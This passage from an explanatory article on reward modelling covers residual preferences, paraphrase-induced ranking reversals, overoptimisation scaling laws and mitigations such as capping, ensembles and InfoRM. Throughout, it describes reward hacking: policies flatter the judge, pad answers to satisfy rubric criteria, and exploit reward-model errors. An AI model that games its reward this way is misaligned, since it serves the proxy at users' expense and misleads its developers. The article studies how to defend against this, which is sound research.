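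To make the reward model sensitive to causal attributes, a language model rewrites a response so that it is better or worse on one of them, and the better version becomes the winner of a new comparison. To make it insensitive to everything else, Crome attaches two existing responses to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Two poems about a goldfish are equally useless to someone with a dripping tap, so the reward model should score them equally there. For a score gap of d, the loss on a tie is

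−½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.13 for a gap of 2.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Crome raised a Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds mismatched questions to the data, reached 83.5%. Crome's largest gain was in safety, from 69.3% to 84.1%, but it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). A version of Crome that compares two responses directly was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of edits that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

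Part of the gain probably comes from the editing model's judgement. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open-weight Gemma-3-27B, the direct-comparison version's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Crome imposes a division on the residual based on a language model's idea of quality, rather than discovering what the residual contains. A merit missing from the causal list can still be rewarded if it matters only for some prompts, as a closing image does in a poem, because the tie labels apply only to unrelated questions. But a missing merit that people value in every answer, such as a warm tone, will be rewarded less.

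Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a causal attribute can change spurious ones, as when making an answer clearer also makes it longer, and that the reverse happens. But their theorem, which shows that training on such edits can recover the true weights, assumes that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones.

As a quick check, analysts can pair the same responses with a mismatched question. If the residual gap between the two sourdough responses stays at 1.5 when the prompt is about a dripping tap, the gap probably has little to do with the quality of the bread advice.

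### Preferences that reverse under rewording

Any part of the residual that reflects a real value should depend on what a response says and how well it says it, while any part that reflects a stable bias should follow a recognisable feature, such as length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides evidence of a part that does neither.

The experiment starts with pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly. Each round finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the score gap, and GPT-4o rewrites the text at those points without changing its meaning. The search stops when the ranking reverses or after 15 rounds. On harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, it reversed 41% of the correct rankings by a Skywork model based on Llama, 38% by one based on Qwen3, and 53% by Beaver-7B, a model trained for safety. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions,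 it reversed 60% to 64%.

These are worst-case rates, because the search looks for wording that causes a reversal. Ordinary paraphrases would reverse far fewer rankings. The Skywork models also ranked only 62% to 64% of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly before the rewrites, so many of their correct rankings may have rested on small gaps in score. Some rewrites also changed the tone. In one example, "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", a breezier version that raters might reasonably dislike.

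The stronger evidence is that nobody could trace the reversals caused by paraphrasing to any particular feature. The same study also reversed rankings by adding a stock phrase to each response, such as a warning that the preferred one may be harmful. Those reversals were easy to trace to the added words, while the influence of a paraphrase was spread thinly across the text. In the Llama-based Skywork model, a learned correction based on sparse-autoencoder features restored 81% of the rankings reversed by stock phrases, but only 21% of those reversed by paraphrases.

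In another reward model, suppressing the 200 features with the most unusual activations on perturbed texts restored 35.4% of the rankings that paraphrasing had reversed, compared with 34.8% for 200 features chosen at random. An analyst would probably find no describable cause for these reversals.

An analyst could estimate how much of an ordinary residual depends on wording by paraphrasing each response ten times, without searching for reversals, and measuring how much the scores vary. Suppose each sourdough response's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across paraphrases. The gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. A residual gap of 0.4 could therefore be due to wording alone, while a gap of 1.5 is large enough to be worth explaining.

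### From the model's score to the rater's choice

Passing an edit test shows that a property affects the reward model's score, but it doesn't show whether the property affects people's choices. Whether developers should keep the property or train it away depends on its effect on those choices.

He and colleagues look for biases by keeping only the descriptions that pass both tests on pairs where the reward model disagrees with the human label. From 50 of RM-Mistral-7B's pairs, they found six likely biases, including padding, more formal wording and unnecessary confidence ranges. They then added these features to losing responses and retrained the model on the results. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such features, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the targeted examples account for only 2.5 points of the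 gain. The difference was larger on another bias test, where the model scored 74.5% with the targeted examples and 70.1% with the ordinary data.

This filter provides weak evidence about what raters want, because a single human label may be a mistake. It also can't detect a bias that raters and the reward model share, since they agree in those cases.

A better test would show people edited responses. Deleting the sourdough warning lowers the score by 0.9, which implies that 71% of raters prefer the version with the warning. Comparing the two versions directly would exaggerate the difference, as with the poem that differed from its copy by one typo. A fairer design compares each version with the same third response. If that response scores 2.1, the original should beat it 71% of the time and the edited version 50%. A hundred raters per comparison would be enough to detect that difference.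 If both versions won equally often, the reward model would have learned to reward warnings that raters don't care about.

### Asking people to choose again

Some residual gaps will remain unexplained after every description has been tried. They may reflect a tacit preference, or noise that the reward model has fitted. Searching for the pairs with the largest residual gaps makes noise more likely, because it favors pairs whose scores contain large errors.

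Choices by new raters, whose judgements were not used to train the reward model, can show whether a residual gap reflects a shared preference or noise. If two responses tie on every named attribute but have a residual gap of 1.5, about 82% of new raters will pick the higher-scoring response if the gap reflects a shared preference, and about half will if it is noise. A result of 65% would mean that the real gap is about 0.6 and the remaining 0.9 is error.

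However, an even split may occur because the raters have no settled preference, or because they have settled but opposite ones. Researchers have to show the same people the same pair again to tell these apart.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants chose between two responses to their own past queries, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 of the pairs again, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. By the same reasoning as for agreement between two raters, this implies that participants picked the response they usually prefer about 80% of the time. Agreement was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, but the sample is too small to be confident of that difference.

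For strong preferences, the same calculation gives 85%, so even a perfect model would be right at most about 85% of the time. The paper's model, which uses twelve named features, was right 72.8% of the time on strong preferences. The remaining 12 points could include tacit preferences, reasons nobody listed, and individual tastes, since the model had no earlier choices from the people it was tested on. The 85% ceiling is rough because it is based on 46 comparisons and treats a change to "about the same" as a disagreement. New raters couldn't easily help, because each participant judged responses about their own life.

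*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes repeat ratings by the same raters and ratings of the same pairs by different raters. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The correlation between different raters was 0.69 for form, 0.47 for overall judgements and 0.45 for meaning. Raters were fairly consistent with themselves but differed from one another, particularly on meaning. They were judging how similar language models' responses were, not which they preferred. If preference data showed the same pattern, much of what looks like noise would be individual judgement.

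Data from *PRISM* suggest the opposite. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The median PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these pairs. Some of those differences may be justified, because the prompts were similar but not identical.

None of these three studies chose its pairs for their large residual gaps. A study that did could show each pair twice to 30 new raters, reversing the order the second time. If raters repeat their choices and agree with one another, the residual reflects a shared preference, but that preference isn't necessarily tacit. The researchers would still have to ask the raters for their reasons, turn each reason into an edit, and see whether the edit changes other people's choices. If an edit does, the preference was only missing from the list.

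## What optimisation does with the residual term

After studying the residual term, a developer still has to decide whether to train a policy on it. This decision can matter even when the residual is small, because training can turn a mild preference among raters into near-certain behaviour in the policy.

### From mild preferences to near-certain behaviour

With a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because r is a sum of two parts, the multiplier is a product:

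exp(r/β) = exp(b·a/β) · exp(u/β).

If two responses tie on every named attribute but one has a residual 1 point higher, raters prefer that one 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. Training multiplies the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the starting model was equally likely to produce either response, a policy trained at β = 0.1 will produce the less popular one about once for every 22,000 times it produces the other, even though raters prefer it 27% of the time.

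Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same formula for a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, one that raters rewarded but that doesn't matter in use. If the spurious feature has a weight of 0.2, a 1-point lead on this feature alone multiplies a response's odds by 1.2 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.1. Gans proves that training can't lower average acceptability if the reward has no spurious part, but can if it has one, even if the reward seemed to predict acceptability well in the training data.

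### Keeping or dropping the whole residual

In an example with invented numbers, a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the developer uses the one with the highest score. Across responses, the attribute part of the score has a variance of 0.75 and the residual has a variance of 0.25. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other, so the full score has a variance of 1. The highest of 16 such scores is on average 1.77 above the mean.

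The developer can choose by the full score or by the attribute part alone. The table gives the average gain in true value over a randomly chosen response:

| | Residual is real value | Residual is bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the residual | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Drop the residual | 1.53 | 1.53 |

If the residual is real value, the full score is the true value, and choosing by it gains the developer all 1.77. If the residual is a bias with no effect on true value, the developer gains only the attribute part, which accounts for 75% of the variance and therefore 75% of the winner's lead, or 1.32. Choosing by the attribute part alone, which has a standard deviation of √0.75 = 0.87, gains 0.87 × 1.77 = 1.53 whether or not the residual is real, because the winner's residual is then average.

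Let p be the probability that the residual is real value. Keeping it pays if

1.77p + 1.32(1 − p) > 1.53,

which holds when p is above about 0.46. The number of responses cancels out, so the threshold is the same for the best of 1,000. If the attribute part supplies a share s of the variance, the threshold is √s/(1 + √s), which is always below one half. In this illustration, a developer with no idea whether the residual is real should keep it, though only just.

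### Harmful residuals and rare large errors

The threshold is higher if the bias does harm. If each point of residual lowers true value by a point, as flattery might by leaving users worse informed, keeping the residual gains only (0.75 − 0.25) × 1.77 = 0.88 and is worthwhile only when p is above 0.73.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters even more. Suppose the residual is 5 for one response in a hundred and 0 for the rest, perhaps because an odd phrase triggers an error in the reward model. Its variance is still about 0.25. If it is a harmless bias, the gains in true value are:

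| Responses to choose from | Drop the residual | Keep a normal bias | Keep a rare, large bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.81 | 2.43 | 1.30 |

With 16 responses, there is a 15% chance that at least one contains the phrase. With 100, the chance is 63%, and a response with the phrase nearly always wins, even if it is otherwise ordinary. Going from 16 responses to 100 therefore makes the result worse, even though the phrase itself is harmless. With 1,000 responses, about ten contain the phrase, and the developer gets the best of those. If the tails are heavy enough for a single error to outweigh everything else, the winner is close to a random draw on the named attributes.

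Rare large residuals aren't automatically a reason to drop the term. If the phrase really did make a response 5 points better, keeping the residual would gain about 4.1 points with 100 responses. For ordinary chat, though, an error in the reward model seems much more likely than one response in a hundred being enormously better for a reason nobody listed, so an extreme residual deserves more suspicion than a moderate one.

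### Overoptimisation

Experiments have shown a similar rise and fall, which researchers call overoptimisation. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

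The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The gold score gained

d(α − γ·d) when choosing the best of n responses, and
d(α − γ·log d) with reinforcement learning,

where α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method. Choosing the best of n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 responses. The researchers settled on the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so their gold scores fell less.

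In the illustration with a normal bias, a fixed 75% of the gain in score was real. Gao and colleagues derive the general form of this rule and point out that, if it alone determined the outcome, true value would never fall as the proxy score rose. They attribute the fall mainly to policies moving beyond the kinds of responses the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length always helps, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after longer ones stop being better. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

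These results are weaker evidence for dropping the residual than they first appear. Almost every analyst lists length as an attribute, so this example would be a failure of the attribute part. The experiment also treats the gold model's entire score as true value, including any biases it learned from people, so it measures only how badly the proxy copies the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want.

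Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of methods such as DPO, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one named bias evidently leaves others for the policy to exploit.

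How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this with a mathematical model in which every response has its own independent reward. In other words, their model has a residual and no attributes. They prove that the gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at most

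√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is now the probability that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. With 40,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 4.4. The gain is then at most 3.0 standard deviations, and allowing a divergence above 4.4 can't raise this limit. Doubling the data raises it only to 3.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). As in Gao and colleagues' work, a reward model took the place of human raters. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns from more data. A residual learned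 from a typical preference dataset can therefore support only a limited amount of optimisation, even if all of it is real value.

### Biases that raters share

A bias in the raters themselves is harder to detect, because neither more data nor a more accurate model of their judgement will remove it. The clearest example is sycophancy, which goes into the residual whenever agreement with the user isn't on the analyst's list. In the experiments with gold models, a policy that learned to flatter the gold model would count as a success. Developers can correct for such a bias once they have identified it, as with the relabelled votes against refusals on LMArena. Dropping the whole residual also protects against biases that nobody has identified yet.

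The strongest evidence for this protection comes from tests with misleading pairs. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to write a short rubric for each prompt and another to judge the responses by it. It compares these judges with ordinary reward models on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs give the worse response the more elaborate style. Five ordinary reward models chose correctly in 45% to 54% of the hard pairs, about as good as guessing. The rubric judges scored 81% to 83%. On easy pairs, the best ordinary model (92%) was slightly ahead of the best rubric judge (91%).

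Part of the gap may have nothing to do with rubrics. A judge that is not rubric-based but writes out its reasoning before deciding reached 76% on the hard pairs. Style is also easy to name and measure, so adjusting for it might have helped the ordinary models without removing everything else in their residuals. The test measures how well judges choose between existing responses, whereas a policy in training can search for new ones that exploit a judge's mistakes.

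### When a reward leaves out something people value

The case for keeping the residual depends on what happens to valuable qualities that the reward omits. In the best-of-16 illustration, dropping a real residual from the reward left the residual at its average level. That result is optimistic, because improving the named attributes may use up space, effort or attention that the omitted qualities also need.

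*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18, and none can go below zero. At first the system improves revenue and engagement quality while the other two fall only slightly, and the total rises to 20, with every attribute at 5. The reward can still increase, so the system keeps taking resources from diversity and well-being until both reach zero and revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1 each. The reward has then risen from 6 to 14.1, and total value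 has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

Their theorem shows that the loss can be as large as you like for any reward that omits at least one valued attribute. It makes these assumptions:

- More of each attribute is better, but all of them compete for a limited resource.
- The system pushes its reward as high as it can go, and the reward never changes.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable.
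- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. (In the example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero.)

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which can't cover every circumstance. It argues that AI researchers should treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering. If that is right, developers can't rely on listing every attribute before they drop the residual.

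For reward models, the theorem is a reason not to score responses by named attributes alone and then optimise without limit. But policies usually train under a penalty or stop early, which breaks the second assumption. Some qualities of a text also don't compete much. For example, a poem can rhyme and have a striking closing image. The residual is only an estimate of the missing qualities, so a reward that includes it can still omit something people value, and then the theorem applies to that reward too.

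Competition between the two parts doesn't necessarily favour keeping the residual. Suppose the attribute part and the residual in the best-of-16 illustration have a correlation of −0.5. If the residual is real value, dropping it now gains 1.09 and keeping it gains 1.33. If it is bias, dropping it gains 1.53 and keeping it gains 1.25, because the bias favours responses with worse named attributes. The probability of real value above which keeping the residual is better rises from 0.46 to 0.53. The theorem depends on unlimited optimisation, so it has little bearing on choosing among a handful of responses.

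### Policies that exploit rubrics

The problem also arises in practice, in experiments with rubrics. Xia and colleagues found that win rates fell as the rubric score rose. Scores for communication style stagnated, and scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. The policy had learned to satisfy more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant points. Between steps 400 and 600 of training, its average response length grew from 3,744 to 5,180.

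Some of the rubrics included conciseness, but its weight was too small to offset the gains from listing more points. A rubric that includes a quality can therefore still fail to protect it, much as a reward that omits the quality would. Removing the residual also doesn't remove length bias, because a policy can lengthen its answers to satisfy more of the written criteria.

The same work provides the best evidence for keeping the residual. Policies trained on an ordinary preference score, alone or combined with the rubric, did better than those trained on the rubric alone, although the language model that judged them may share some of the reward model's biases.

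### Reducing the residual's weight

A developer can give the residual partial weight. In the original illustration, if the developer chooses by b·a + w·u, with w between 0 and 1, the best w is p, the probability that the residual is real value. At p = 0.5, giving the residual half weight gains 1.59 on average, compared with 1.55 for keeping all of it and 1.53 for dropping it. Half weight is also best if half of the residual's variance is certainly real value and the other half is an independent bias.

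A cap offers more protection against rare large errors. If it keeps every residual between −0.2 and 0.2, the residuals of two responses can differ by at most 0.4. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds between them by at most exp(4), or about 55, whereas an uncapped gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. But a cap also gives an exceptional response little more credit than one that is only slightly better than average.

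Researchers have tested limits of this kind, though not with a weight based on how much of the residual is likely to be real. The robots with a learned correction to a hand-written reward used a hard cap and did better than robots with an ordinary learned reward. For chat, Xia and colleagues standardised each of their five rubric dimensions before averaging, so that none could dominate. The average Arena-Hard score late in training rose from 67.4 to 72.5. Averaging without standardising lowered it to 64.8, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

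Standardising doesn't always limit the residual's influence, because it scales up a small residual, as whitening does. A developer who distrusts the residual should therefore cap that influence directly.

### Penalising uncertainty and unusual responses

Another approach is to trust a high score less when the reward model has little evidence for it. One way to do this is to train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the average. Suppose one response averages 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and another averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After subtracting one standard deviation, the scores are 1.6 and 1.8, so the second response ranks higher.

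Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found such ensembles reduce overoptimisation in policy training. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says they "do not eliminate" it. An ensemble can catch chance patterns that only some of its members have learned, but not a bias the raters share, because all the members learn from the same choices and will agree.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, present a reward model called InfoRM that tries to filter out irrelevant features before they reach the score. InfoRM compresses each response into a vector z and trains it to maximise

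information in z about which response won − c · information in z about the text,

where c sets how strongly it compresses. A feature of the text has to help predict raters' choices to be worth its cost.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had flagged as exploiting the reward model usually had compressed vectors far from those of the starting policy's responses. Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average while allowing for correlations between the entries of z. They penalise large distances during training and use the share of outliers to warn developers when to stop. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, policies trained with InfoRM beat those trained with a standard reward model, and the distance penalty improved them further.

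A shared bias in the residual, such as a taste for flattery, helps predict raters' choices, so InfoRM's filter tends to keep it. The filter may remove a real merit that matters in only a few comparisons, because keeping it improves prediction too little. The distance penalty has a similar weakness, since a response can be unusual because it is unusually good. InfoRM is therefore better suited to removing fitted noise and catching policies that over-optimise the reward than to deciding which of the raters' preferences should count.

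The ordinary penalty for departing from the starting model is a cruder way to be cautious. Gans recommends a stronger penalty when the reward may be wrong. But raising the penalty's weight, β, weakens the attribute part and the residual by the same factor, so it doesn't favour the part the developer trusts. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score a policy achieved at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

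### Deciding later, or asking people

Gans suggests that developers can also leave a disputed preference out of training and apply it afterwards. They could train the policy on the attribute part, have it write several responses to each prompt, and use the residual only to choose among them. If the residual later turns out to reward flattery, they can set its weight to zero without retraining the policy. Gans proves that a policy optimised strongly enough for one set of weights does worse under some other set than a system that chooses afterwards from all the starting model's possible responses. But a real system can examine only a few of these, so he sees a case for building preferences into the policy when generating several responses is too slow or expensive. The argument is theoretical, and he doesn't test it on a language model.

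Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the reward repeatedly. In their example, the designer should reward revenue and engagement quality at the start, when both are scarce, but change the reward once all four attributes are equal. They prove that regular updates guarantee improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. For a reward model, updating means collecting new comparisons of the policy's current responses and refitting the model.

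Gao and colleagues estimate how much this could help. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants α and γ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by

γ · d · log k.

Four stages would add 1.39γd. The benefit can't keep growing indefinitely as the stages get shorter. Gao and colleagues offer the formula as an analysis, not an experimental result. New comparisons can correct bad extrapolation, but they don't reduce the constant share of the gain that goes to ordinary noise.

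New human judgements would be most useful where the residual decides the outcome. A developer could send a response to a human reviewer whenever its residual is above a set limit, or whenever dropping the residual would change which response scores highest. Gans lists human review among the actions a deployed system can take after scoring a response, but his paper doesn't test this either.

Reviewers would have more work than the distribution of ordinary responses suggests. In the best-of-16 illustration, a residual above 1 occurs in about 2% of all responses but about 11% of the winners, because choosing by the full score favours high residuals. Reviewers could catch many of the reward model's mistakes. They are less likely to catch a bias they share with the original raters, unless the developer tells them what to look for or asks them to judge something the raters couldn't check, such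 as whether the user was still satisfied with a flattering answer a week later.
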